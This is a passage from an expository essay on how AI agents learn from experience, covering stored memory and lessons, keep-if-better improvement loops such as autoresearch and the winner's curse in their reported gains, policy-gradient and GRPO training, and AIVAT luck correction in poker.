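The lessons went wrong when the model combined puzzles of different kinds, dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, or learned the details of a few examples instead of the method behind them. In an online shopping test, one stored routine kept the agent clicking "Next" instead of buying the product. The agent did better after the researchers deleted that routine.

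Zhang and colleagues also let four models run their own memory through a general coding agent, with permission to inspect, revise and delete anything:

| Model | No memory | Best result along the way | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

They conclude that memory first helps and then declines even in strong models. But the highest of many noisy measurements usually overstates a model's performance, so some decline after it is expected. Comparing the last column with the first avoids this problem. Two models ended lower than they started without memory, one ended level and one ended higher. If each percentage comes from 50 puzzles, as in their other tests, the differences amount to no more than five puzzles. The table gives little reason to think that a model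 does worse with a mature memory than with none, though it does suggest that 400 steps of experience helped surprisingly little.

### Keeping the original records

If lessons lose information, an agent could keep its transcripts and draw conclusions only when it needs them. Wang and colleagues do this in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, using a method they call Anti-Persistence. After each task, the agent stores the transcript and the result. Before the next task, it fetches similar transcripts and either reads them directly or writes temporary guidance from them. The guidance may copy actions that worked, set out a general plan or warn against past mistakes. The agent discards the guidance when the task ends.

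To choose between these options, the agent looks at how each one did on similar tasks and picks the highest value of

average reward + c√(ln N / n)

where N is the number of similar past attempts it looked up, n is the number of those that used the option, and c sets the weight of the second term. As in the UCB method from the button tasks, this bonus keeps one unlucky result from ruling an option out. The average gives more weight to recent and closely related tasks, and the reward includes a small deduction for the cost of writing guidance.

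Averaged over three models and three benchmarks, agents had these success rates on new tasks:

| What the agent kept | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 40.6% |
| Lessons | 49.0% |
| Lessons and transcripts | 49.3% |
| Transcripts | 53.5% |
| Transcripts, with temporary guidance | 59.9% |

Anti-Persistence did better than both stored lessons and transcripts alone in all nine combinations. Adding lessons to the transcripts made agents do worse on average than keeping only the transcripts.

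This design limits how long a misreading can last. If the export agent concludes from one failure that it should switch tools, that conclusion is gone the next day, and the agent can reread the record. But the transcript of a run that followed bad advice stays in memory, so later guidance may repeat the mistake. The agent also fetches only a few similar runs, so it may miss the 264 good nights unless the record includes a count.

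Zhang and colleagues found a similar advantage for original transcripts over stored lessons, with exceptions. On household tasks, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 54% of the time without memory, 90% with all its transcripts, and between 58% and 85% with four kinds of stored lessons. On a set of app-based tasks, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 74% of the time with lessons written by one method and 70% with the best version of the transcripts.

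Kumar (2026), in *The bitter lesson for agent memory* on the software company Hatchery's blog, reports that with strong models, dreaming brought no gain over searchable logs. In *Agentics*, theahura (2026), whose company had built a product around stored transcripts, found that searching them didn't help agents with programming tasks when the agents had other sources of context. Automatic reviews of the transcripts didn't help much either unless a person took part. Programming may be a special case, because the code itself already contains the result of earlier work.

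Records also go out of date, and an agent that keeps them all can then do worse than one with no memory. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study in which the facts changed after an agent had stored them. An agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21, while one without memory scored 0.31. Dreaming favors recent information, which would help in such a case. It makes sense to replace outdated facts but keep adding up results, at least until there is evidence that a tool's success rate has changed.

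### Testing a lesson before storing it

An agent can test a lesson before deciding whether to keep it. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, treat each new lesson as a hypothesis. The model has to write down when the lesson applies, what the agent should do differently, what effect this should have and how a program can check it. The agent then does a set of test tasks with and without the lesson before the lesson can enter its permanent memory.

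The tests include new tasks on which the lesson should help, cases that look similar but where it shouldn't apply, and tasks that the agent could already do. The system stores the lesson only if

G ≥ η, F ≤ δ and D ≤ β

where G is the average gain on the new tasks, F is the share of misleading cases in which the lesson did harm or failed to have its stated effect, and D is the average loss on tasks that the agent could already do. The other three letters are limits that the developer sets. If a lesson helps but also causes harm in a recognisable group of cases, the model may narrow its conditions once and try again.

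In a preliminary study, Tang and colleagues found that broad lessons did much more harm than specific ones when applied outside their proper scope, and that narrowing the broad lessons often preserved their benefit. They report that with the full method, 3.6% of the stored updates were harmful and the agent failed 5.0% of the misleading cases.

The misleading cases could catch Qwen's mistake in Nakayashiki's experiment, where it applied its advice about a failed backup to the next day's first choice. A test with a fresh run and two working tools would have exposed the mistake, and Qwen could then have narrowed the lesson.

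The result of such a test can still be due to luck if the test is small. If an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks and a lesson has no effect, a test of five tasks with the lesson and five without will still show a gain of at least 20 points 34% of the time. With 100 tasks each way, a gain that large would almost never appear by chance. Tang and colleagues' theoretical guarantee therefore relies on confidence limits from fresh test cases, and an agent that tries out many lessons needs more of these cases.

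The conditions of the test matter as much as its size. If the agent repeats the export after the server has recovered, the better tool will usually work, and the lesson to avoid it won't help. But in a simulation that replays the recorded error every time, the same lesson would look excellent.

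## Overnight loops that keep whatever scores better

In a keep-if-better loop, an agent proposes a change, a program scores the result, and the loop keeps the change if the score improves. For a single change, this test is safer than trusting a written lesson. But a loop may make a hundred comparisons in a night, and some changes will pass only by luck.

### Autoresearch

The best-known example is *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), released in March 2026 by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding employee of OpenAI. An agent tries to improve the training of a small language model and may edit only one file, which holds the model and its training method. The agent changes something, trains the model for five minutes, and measures how well it predicts text outside the training data, in bits per byte (lower is better). If the score improves, the agent keeps the change and builds on it.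 Otherwise it undoes the change and tries something else. The agent can run about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight.

Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together made the training of a larger model 11% faster. According to adlrocha, in *Auto-research*, the time to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) adds that the agent had searched on a 12-layer model and that the benefits of the changes added up.

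Critics pointed out that automated searches of this kind are years old. Karpathy replied that the older systems were far weaker because they could not write arbitrary code or learn from earlier experiments. An agent may well propose better changes, but like the older systems, it still has to tell a good change from a lucky run.

According to adlrocha, some gains from one autoresearch session did not replicate in the next. The agent even kept a change of random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training, but the same seed didn't help in a later session.

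### How many improvements luck would produce

Suppose that every change the agent tries is useless, so that scores differ only by luck. The loop compares each new score with the best so far. After the starting run and n − 1 changes, the next score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the n + 1 scores, so it is the best with probability 1/(n + 1). The expected number of "improvements" in 700 experiments is therefore

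1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701 ≈ 6.1

In *How I Built Eval Tools for Karpathy's Autoresearch*, Sharon describes having six improvements after 700 experiments and no confidence in any of them. Luck alone would produce about six apparent improvements. Some of the six may still be real, because many of the rejected changes were probably harmful and so less likely to score better by chance.

Karpathy's 20 improvements are well above the six expected from luck, but that expected number rises if the comparison starts afresh more often. Seven sessions of 100 useless experiments would produce about 29 lucky improvements. The faster training of the larger model is better evidence, since luck in five-minute runs of the small model would not carry over to the larger one. But it only supports the 20 changes as a group, and some of them may do nothing.

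The size of the gains also helps distinguish them from luck. In sample output from Sharon's tool, the noise is about 0.001 bits per byte. If identical runs vary with that standard deviation, the luckiest of 100 would typically be about 0.0025 better than the average. In one overnight session, Karpathy's agent lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697, a gain more than ten times as large. Most of that improvement must be real, at least on the text used for scoring. A single gain of 0.001 could easily be luck, and confirming it would take about 16 runs of each version, or 2 hours and 40 minutes in total.

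Lucky improvements are more common if the loop reruns the current version for every comparison. Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, tested this with a version of autoresearch on an Apple M4. The rule accepted a change that only renamed a variable 8 times out of 20. With one run of each version, a useless change should pass half the time. Their runs were very short, and identical runs had a standard deviation of 0.038, so the noise was much greater than in Sharon's example. They also cite a study of 693 runs in which about one useless change in seven would have received credit.

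Luck matters more as a search goes on. *Rehearse* (2026) examines logs of another automated research system and reports that 70% of changes improved the score in the first two rounds, but only 43% did from the sixth round on. The average successful improvement also shrank from 3.6% to 0.3%. The measurement noise doesn't shrink with it, so a rule that worked early in the run may later accept mostly changes that scored better by chance.

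### Running the winner again

The simplest check is to run the winner again with new random seeds. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a loop that first runs one fixed configuration several times to measure the noise. It then reruns the best few candidates with seeds it hasn't used before, and accepts a result only if it beats the baseline by at least twice the noise. Finally, the loop removes the agent's edits one at a time to see which ones matter. Doing the same with Karpathy's 20 changes would show how many of them contributed to the 11%.

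Such reruns can reverse a conclusion. The best configuration in *MedForge-RSI* (2026), a study of a system that learns to detect fake medical images, scored 87.0. Two more runs of the same configuration scored 76.5 and 74.5, which brought the average to 79.3, about the same as without any learning. In *Phantom Gains* (2026), training a model on its own most common answers raised accuracy by 4.0 points with one seed but lowered it by 2.8 and 1.0 points with two others. A bad first result can also mislead. *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026) reports large losses from some settings of a program that rewrites instructions, but most of the loss disappeared when the experimenters repeated those settings with other seeds.

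Testing the same trained model on more questions does not replace these reruns. In the project behind *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), retraining with a different seed caused about twice as much variation as the choice of test questions. The usual error bar covers only the variation from the choice of questions.

Rerunning a test also doesn't expose luck if the same submission always gets the same score. Zanolini and Le describe a public challenge to design a circuit that uses fewer resources for an attack with a quantum computer. The test inputs depended on the submission, which included a number that had no effect on the circuit. Participants could try different numbers on their own computers until they got favourable inputs, and 19 of 400 accepted submissions were obtained this way. Zanolini and Le recommend drawing the inputs only after a participant submits a circuit.

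### The winner's curse

Loops that rewrite an agent's instructions have a similar problem. They decide which changes to keep by scoring them on a set of test questions, called the selection set. A new instruction may do well on 16 questions because it happens to suit them. Testing whether it is better in general requires a held-out set of questions that never influence the choice.

The tendency of a winner's score to overstate its quality is called the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, calculate its size for a loop that scores several candidates on new items and picks the best. On average, the winner's measured gain exceeds its true gain by

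(1 − h²) × σ × κ

where σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured scores, and h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences in quality. The last factor, κ, is the expected highest value among that many draws from a standard normal distribution. For four candidates it is about 1.03. The full formula also includes the average error that all candidates share, which is zero on new items.

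Suppose four candidates are equally good, so h² is zero and the entire spread is noise. If the noise variance between candidates is 0.05 per item, which means that any two of them get different results on 10% of items, the winner's score overstates its gain by

√(0.05 / 16) × 1.03 = 5.8 percentage points

on 16 items, and by

√(0.05 / 256) × 1.03 = 1.4 points

on 256. The loop gains nothing by choosing between these candidates, but with 16 items it reports an improvement of almost six points.

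Selection works better when candidates really differ. If their true quality has the same standard deviation as the noise on 16 items, 5.6 points, then h² is one half. The winner's score is still 4.1 points too high, but the winner is also 4.1 points better than the average candidate. Picking the highest score is then useful, as long as nobody treats that score as an accurate measure of the winner's quality.

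A loop that keeps only changes with positive scores can still keep harmful ones. Suppose a change lowers accuracy by 5 points and the measurement has a standard error of 5 points. The change has a 16% chance of appearing to help, and when it does, the measured gain averages 2.6 points. If the loop tries many such changes, accuracy can fall steadily even though every change it kept was logged as an improvement.

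### What loops report and what they gain

Hu and Tang tested how much this matters by having small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model was given its current instruction and four mistakes, and wrote four new versions. The loop scored these and kept the best one if it scored higher than the current instruction, a rule known as greedy acceptance. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types, sorting messages to a bank into 77 types, and solving school mathematics problems.

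For their main study, Hu and Tang fixed the hypotheses and design in advance. They ran each setting eight times for 20 rounds and measured the real gains on 600 held-out items. The mistakes that the model saw came from a separate set, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. These are the results for greedy acceptance, in percentage points:

| Model and task | Real gain, 16 items | Excess score, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items | Excess score, 256 items |
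|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, question types | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7 billion parameters, question types | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, bank messages | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, mathematics | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The excess, which is the final instruction's score on the selection set minus its held-out accuracy, was 13 to 20 points with 16 items and 1 to 5 points with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four settings, but not for bank messages (p = 0.058). In that setting, the average reported gain with 16 items was 12.5 points, although real accuracy fell slightly.

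More items also led to better instructions for sorting questions, but Hu and Tang found no clear benefit for mathematics. A more precise score can't help much when the model rarely proposes anything better. In preliminary runs, they scored every proposal on held-out items. The first rewrite often improved a one-sentence instruction for sorting questions. After the first round, only 4 to 39% of rewrites helped, depending on the model and task, and rewrites lowered the score on average in every setting.

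The formula applies most directly to the first round, where it agreed with the average result. After Hu and Tang adjusted it to count only accepted changes, it predicted an overstatement of 9.0 points with 16 items, and the loops averaged 9.1. Results in individual settings were several points above or below the predictions, so the formula is better for planning a test than for correcting a particular score.

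Newer models and better starting instructions did not remove the problem. Hu and Tang had Qwen3.5-4B try to improve an already competent instruction for sorting questions. With 16 items, the loops' average reported gain was 14.8 points, but real accuracy fell by 1.5 points. With 256 items, the reported gain was 6.0 points and the real gain was 4.6. Hu and Tang added half of these runs after seeing the first results, so this evidence is weaker than the main study's.

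GEPA, a widely used program for improving instructions, also reported much larger gains than it achieved. Starting from a strong instruction and using a selection set of 16 items, it reported a gain of 25 points on each of the two sorting tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. A larger selection set made GEPA's reports more accurate but didn't make its instructions detectably better. The larger set used more of the testing budget, so GEPA could try far fewer versions.

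### Using the same items again

The formula assumes new items for each decision, but most loops reuse one selection set. In the main study, the excess in the current instruction's score grew as they did so:

| Items in the selection set | Rounds 1–3 | Rounds 4–10 | Rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.6 points | 11.8 points | 13.6 points |
| 64 | 3.6 points | 5.9 points | 7.2 points |
| 256 | 0.0 points | 0.7 points | 1.7 points |

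These figures leave out the starting instruction's luck on the same items. The excess grew more slowly in later rounds, probably because a new instruction must be equally lucky or much better to replace one that scored ten points too high. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. Lock-in is also why 700 useless autoresearch experiments would produce only about six false improvements instead of 350.

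Lock-in can make a loop reject good changes, but it also protects against bad ones. In a small preliminary test, Hu and Tang drew new items for every round. Over three runs, these loops accepted 33 changes, compared with 16 when the loops reused their items. Of the accepted changes, 39% were harmful, compared with 25% with reused items, and the final gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. Three runs are too few to be conclusive, and the loops with new items also had fewer valid proposals to choose from. But the result suggests that new items alone may not help if the loop still accepts every change that raises the score even slightly.

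### Measuring the gain on held-out items

A loop can keep its selection rule and still report its progress accurately. Hu and Tang scored only the starting instruction and a late one on 64 items that the loop had not used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number a loop with 16 items uses to choose its changes. It removed the average bias and reduced the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points.

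An error of 5.7 points is still large, since the average real gain in those runs was 6.2 points. Doubling the held-out set to 128 items reduced the error to 4.4. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred items. Those items also have to stay separate from selection, and they no longer are if a developer keeps changing the loop until the held-out result improves.

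Kahn reports that Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, ran autoresearch on company data overnight and got a 19% improvement after 37 experiments. If the 19% was measured on the same data that the loop used to select changes, part of it is probably due to the winner's curse.

### Acceptance as a betting game

A loop could also require stronger evidence before accepting a change. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a test that works like a betting game. The current and proposed versions answer the same questions, and the test counts only those that exactly one version gets right, each as a win or a loss for the proposed version.

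The game starts with a wealth of 1, and each bet stakes half of the current wealth on the new version. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. The loop accepts the change as soon as the wealth reaches 20, and rejects it if the questions run out first. Seven straight wins bring the wealth to 17.1 and eight bring it to 25.6, so a change needs eight wins if it has no losses and ten wins if it has one.

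If the new version is no better, each bet is fair at best, so the average wealth can't rise above 1. If more than one in 20 useless changes reached a wealth of 20, stopping the bets at that point would bring the average above 1, which is impossible. The chance of accepting a useless change is therefore at most 5%, even though the loop checks the wealth after every question and can stop at any time.

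ZayxShawn compared the test with greedy acceptance in two kinds of experiment, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and a selection set of 40 questions. In the first, the starting instruction contained a harmful sentence, and removing it brought a large improvement. The results for school mathematics were:

| Model and rule | Changes accepted per run | Share that didn't help | Gain in accuracy |
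|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, greedy | 3.4 | 42% | 57 points |
| 1.5 billion, PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 57 points |
| 3 billion, greedy | 3.0 | 30% | 54 points |
| 3 billion, PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 74 points |

The 20-point difference with the larger model could be due to chance, because the greedy results varied widely over only five runs. A conventional test with a fixed number of questions did as well as PACE here, so the main benefit came from requiring stronger evidence rather than from betting. When ZayxShawn used a milder harmful sentence, greedy acceptance gained 18 points and PACE gained 14.

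In the second experiment, no large improvement was available and the models answered with some randomness. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run on the mathematics task, and 72 to 100% of them didn't help. PACE accepted at most one change per model over three runs. Greedy acceptance reduced the smallest model's accuracy by 4.9 points, but the largest model's accuracy ended where it started. The changes that didn't help include those that had no effect, so a high rate of them doesn't always mean much harm.

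The 5% limit applies to one change at a time, and ZayxShawn acknowledges that it doesn't cover a whole run. A run that tests 100 useless changes could accept five of them on average without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee also assumes that the test questions didn't influence the change. If a loop uses the same questions to pick the best of four candidates and then to test it, or has used them in earlier rounds, the 5% limit may not hold.

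The test can also reject real improvements. Suppose a new version is better on 7.5% of questions and worse on 2.5%, for a gain of 5 points. On 40 questions, it would win about three times, and the test would accept it less than 1% of the time. More questions would help here. But because each loss halves the wealth, the wealth tends to grow only when a change wins more than 63% of the questions where the two versions differ. A change that wins 60% of them is a real improvement, but the test would usually reject it even with thousands of questions. Smaller bets would solve this, but the wealth would take longer to reach 20.

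### Do stricter rules improve the final result?

ZayxShawn found that a stricter rule prevented useless changes and sometimes protected accuracy. Hu and Tang, however, found no rule that reliably beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. The studies differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | PACE | Hu and Tang's main study |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the models answering | 0.5 to 3 billion parameters | 1.5 and 7 billion parameters |
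| Tasks | School mathematics, multiple-choice science | Question types, bank messages, school mathematics |
| New versions per round | 1 | 4 |
| Selection items | Usually 40 | 16, 64 or 256 |
| Runs per condition | 3 to 5 | 8 |
| Available improvements | One planted improvement, or none of any size | Frequent at first for question types, rare elsewhere |

The last row probably matters most. If nothing better is available, a rule that rejects everything is ideal. If one change improves accuracy by 57 points, even a very strict rule will accept it. Sorting questions offered several moderate improvements, and a strict rule missed many of them. Hu and Tang's main study compared greedy acceptance with an ordinary statistical test at the 5% level, which gave these real gains in points:

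| Model and task | Greedy, 16 items | Strict test, 16 items | Greedy, 64 items | Strict test, 64 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, question types | 13.7 | 6.3 | 18.5 | 14.6 |
| 7 billion, question types | 14.0 | 1.8 | 19.8 | 13.6 |
| 1.5 billion, bank messages | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| 1.5 billion, mathematics | 1.5 | 0.0 | −1.1 | 2.7 |

The strict test did worse where there was the most room for improvement, and about as well elsewhere. It may have helped in mathematics with 64 items, but that difference could be luck.

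Two less demanding rules did no better overall than greedy acceptance. One chose the best candidate on half the items and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. With 16 items, it ended an average of 1.6 points lower than greedy acceptance. The other used earlier runs to estimate how often changes help, and ended 2.1 points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the results don't show that greedy acceptance is better, but they make a large benefit from either rule unlikely.

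Hu and Tang did not include PACE in these runs. They tested it on single decisions with new items, where it avoided the loss that greedy acceptance caused with 16 items but gained almost nothing. In preliminary whole runs with 16 items, a related betting test never accepted a change. It therefore avoided the 5.4-point loss that greedy acceptance had on bank messages, but missed a gain of 15.8 points on sorting questions. The loss on bank messages did not recur in the main study, where greedy acceptance ended only 0.6 points below its starting point.

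Lock-in may explain another part of the disagreement. Hu and Tang's loops scored each instruction once and stored the result, so a lucky score made later changes less likely to be accepted. In ZayxShawn's second experiment, the greedy rule accepted more useless changes per run than luck would produce in 700 attempts against a stored best score. That loop therefore probably rescored the current version each round, so a lucky score would not have kept blocking later changes. An experiment that varied only whether the current version is rescored could test this explanation.

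### A test for benchmarks that loops reuse

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes of false improvements when a loop keeps using the same benchmark. The loop picks the luckiest of several candidates in a round, performs many tests over the whole run, and bases new candidates on earlier results from the same items. Neither PACE nor an ordinary test accounts for all three. The paper's method, REUSE, is designed to keep the chance of even one false improvement in an entire run below a chosen limit, such as 5%.

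REUSE does this by restricting what the proposing model learns. The model can study separate development data freely, but from the selection set it learns only which candidate REUSE accepted, or that it accepted none. It never sees a score. After p accepted changes in t − 1 rounds with K candidates each, there are

C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ

possible sequences of decisions, where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose the p rounds in which REUSE accepted a change. Each sequence leads to particular candidates, and REUSE divides its allowed error among all of them. A candidate in round t gets

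δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹]

where α is the limit for the whole run. REUSE uses part of δ to decide whether the candidate is better, and the rest to calculate a minimum size for the improvement.

With a 5% limit, eight candidates and half of δ for the decision, a candidate in the first round must win at least 11 questions without a loss. By round 50, after three accepted changes, a candidate must win at least 48. The rule therefore makes large early improvements fairly easy to accept and small later ones very hard to accept.

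Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a loop in which a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters proposed changes to a program that predicts types of forest cover. Each run lasted 200 rounds with up to eight candidates per round. They repeated every method 30 times and checked accepted changes on 50,000 held-out examples. With 2,000 selection items, the results were:

| Rule | Real gain | Changes accepted per run | False improvements in 30 runs |
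|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice of the best candidate | 7.04 points | 13.0 | 75 |
| Test at 5% for each candidate, similar to PACE | 6.45 points | 6.4 | 4 |
| 5% divided equally over all 1,600 tests | 2.35 points | 1.3 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 points | 3.2 | 0 |

REUSE did much better than equal division because it allowed more error in the early rounds, when the large improvements were available. With 10,000 items, all four rules gained between 6.90 and 7.23 points, and REUSE again accepted no false improvements.

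Greedy acceptance reached the same final accuracy as REUSE, even though 19% of its changes didn't help. This fits Hu and Tang's finding that fewer false changes don't necessarily lead to a better final version. REUSE is still useful if each change adds complexity or needs maintenance, since it achieved the same gain with a quarter as many changes. It also overstated its gain by only 0.05 points, which could have been chance, compared with 0.43 points for greedy acceptance.

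Agents usually have much smaller benchmarks. If two versions of an agent got different results on 10% of the 187 shopping tasks that Ouyang and colleagues used for ReasoningBank, that would be about 19 tasks. A candidate could win 11 of those in the first round, but it couldn't win 48 in round 50 because there are only about 19. Autoresearch doesn't meet the conditions for REUSE either, because its agent sees every score and uses it to decide what to try next.

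## Reinforcement learning from final results

Reinforcement learning makes many small changes to a model's weights, whereas a keep-if-better loop accepts or rejects a whole change at once. The model attempts tasks many times, each attempt receives a reward, and training makes the actions in attempts with higher rewards slightly more likely. Any single result has little influence on the weights. The reward may come from an answer key, a set of software tests, another model or a user's rating.

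### How a reward changes the weights

The basic method is the policy gradient. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training moves the weights in the direction

∇J = average over runs of Σₜ (R − b) × ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where J is the average reward, R is the reward for the run, aₜ is the action at step t, and sₜ is what the model had seen by then. The term ∇ log π is the direction in which the weights must move to make that action more likely. The baseline b is the reward expected beforehand, so a run that beats it makes its actions more likely and a run that falls short makes them less likely. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trace the method to REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992.

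Suppose action A succeeds 80% of the time and action B 60%. A success earns 1 and a failure 0. The agent currently picks each action half the time, so the baseline is 0.7. If a single weight z sets the probability of choosing A, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), then ∇ log π is 1 − p after A and −p after B. Each run pushes z as follows:

| What happened | How often | Push towards A |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeded | 40% | +0.15 |
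| A failed | 10% | −0.35 |
| B succeeded | 30% | −0.15 |
| B failed | 20% | +0.35 |

The push goes the wrong way in 40% of runs, but it averages +0.05. Over 100 runs, the average has about a 1% chance of pointing the wrong way.

The baseline reduces the variance of the push without changing its average. Without a baseline, every success would push towards the action that produced it, and failures would have no effect. The average push would still be +0.05, but the variance would be about 3.5 times as large, so training would need about 3.5 times as many runs for the same precision.

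### Small steps and written rules

Now suppose the agent tries A and B once each and compares them. The results differ in

0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 44%

of such pairs. In 0.12 / 0.44 = 27% of the pairs that differ, B looks better. An agent that adopted whichever action won its first decisive trial would therefore choose wrongly more than a quarter of the time. After 10 pairs, B is still ahead 11% of the time. After 30 pairs the figure is 3%, and after 100 it is below 0.1%.

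Averaging works only if the agent keeps trying both actions, so the size of each update matters. Training multiplies every update by a number called the learning rate. At a rate of 0.1, one failure of A lowers the probability of choosing it from 50% to 49.1%. A thousand runs would typically raise that probability to about 94%, even though hundreds of them would lower it. At a rate of 10, the same failure would lower it from 50% to 3%. The agent would then rarely try A again, which is the hot stove effect.

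A written lesson has no learning rate to limit how much one outcome changes an agent's behavior. An agent can write "After an error, use B" after a single error, and a later run may follow that rule completely. In Nakayashiki's tests, a lesson from one chance failure led some models to the worse tool, so it acted like a very large training step. This comparison is an inference from how the two methods work, because Nakayashiki tested only written lessons, and it doesn't hold for the models that never switched.

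Learning quickly can also be an advantage. If an error message says that the account has been closed, a written note can prevent the next failure, while an agent trained at a low learning rate would need many more failures to learn the same thing.

### Comparing attempts at the same task

Many developers train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model attempts the same task several times, and the other attempts supply the baseline. Attempt i gets the score

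Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

and this score takes the place of R − b. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, apply the formula to whole agent runs, so every word the model wrote during a run gets the same score.

Imagine eight practice attempts at the nightly export. All eight begin by choosing the better tool, seven succeed, and one hits a server error. The failed attempt scores −2.65 and each success +0.38. These scores add up to zero. Since all eight made the same first choice, the pushes on that choice cancel, and the unlucky failure can't turn the model against the tool. (The cancellation is only approximate in versions that adjust for the length of a run.)

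The rest of the failed attempt has no such protection. If that attempt was the only one in its group that listed the files first, training makes listing files slightly less likely, even though listing them had nothing to do with the error. In other groups, training will penalize other harmless details, and over many groups these mistakes average out.

If all attempts in a group succeed or all fail, the agent learns nothing from that group. With a tool that works 88% of the time, all eight attempts succeed in 36% of groups.

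Dividing by the standard deviation can do harm when the outcome itself is random. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to state the probability of uncertain events, with the logarithm of the probability given to the actual result as the reward. Suppose an event has a true chance of 80%, and half of a group's forecasts say 80% and half say 90%. This is how much better or worse the 90% forecasts score:

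| | Event happens | Event does not happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | +0.12 | −0.69 | −0.04 |
| After dividing by the standard deviation | +2 | −2 | +1.2 |

The original reward correctly favours 80%, because it penalises an overconfident forecaster heavily for a rare miss. Division makes a miss count no more than a hit, so training favours 90%. Ranking forecasts by which came closer to the result has the same flaw.

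In a simulation, the GRPO model moved to the most extreme forecasts available, 1% and 99%. Its stated probabilities were off by 24 percentage points on average, compared with 0.2 points when Bereket and Leskovec left out the division. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of gene experiments, and the average error was 29 points with the division and 4 without it. In both tests, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50% was nearly the same with or without the division, so a developer who checked only that share would have missed the overconfidence.

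### Subtracting luck in poker

Averaging over many results removes the effect of luck slowly, and subtracting the luck is faster if someone can measure it. This works well in poker because the records contain the cards, and anyone can calculate how likely each card was.

Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, describe a match in which professionals beat the program Claudico over 80,000 hands. Poker players consider the margin huge, but it was only on the edge of statistical significance. Their method, AIVAT, corrects a player's winnings after every chance event. In its simplest form, the correction for a card is

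average estimated value over all possible cards − estimated value after the card dealt

Suppose a player's position is worth 60 chips if a good card comes, which happens a quarter of the time, and −20 chips otherwise, so its average value is zero. If the good card comes and the player wins 70 chips, AIVAT subtracts 60 and records a gain of 10. If a bad card comes and the player loses 25, AIVAT adds 20 and records a loss of 5.

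The estimates don't have to be right for the corrections to be fair. If someone wrongly valued the good card at 40 chips, the average would be −5, and the corrections would be −45 after a good card and +15 after a bad one. Weighted by how often each card comes up, these corrections still average zero, so a poor estimate removes less luck but doesn't favour either player.

AIVAT applies the same idea to choices with known probabilities. A good poker program bluffs at random, so an analyst who knows how often it bluffs can treat a bluff as a chance event, like the deal of a card. The analyst can also average over all the private hands the program might have held, weighted by how likely it was to bet the same way with each. In simulated games of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, AIVAT used one player's strategy to reduce the standard deviation from 26.0 to 8.1 chips per hand, so about a tenth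 as many hands give the same precision.

*DeepStack* (2017) reports that 33 professional poker players played 44,852 games against the program DeepStack. The program won an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind per game. The big blind is the larger of two forced opening bets, and 50 thousandths is a sizable margin for a professional. AIVAT's correction for luck lowered the average slightly, to 486. It also cut the standard deviation by 85%, so each corrected game gave as much information as about 44 uncorrected ones. The average went from just over four standard errors above zero to more than 20. Eleven players finished their 3,000 games, and DeepStack's lead was statistically significant against ten of them, even in these short matches.

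A correction can even reverse the apparent result. The poker program Pluribus lost money overall in a match with five humans at the table, but the AIVAT correction showed that it had played better than they had (Kim and Sandholm, 2026, *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*).

They also show how to abuse the method. Using the records of that match, they chose the estimated values after seeing the results and made all 14 players appear to win more than two big blinds per hand. This is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss. By choosing other values, they could make the same player appear to have won or lost. They conclude that analysts must choose the estimates before they see the games. An agent that decides after each failure how much of it was bad luck can mislead itself in the same way.

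### Subtracting luck during training

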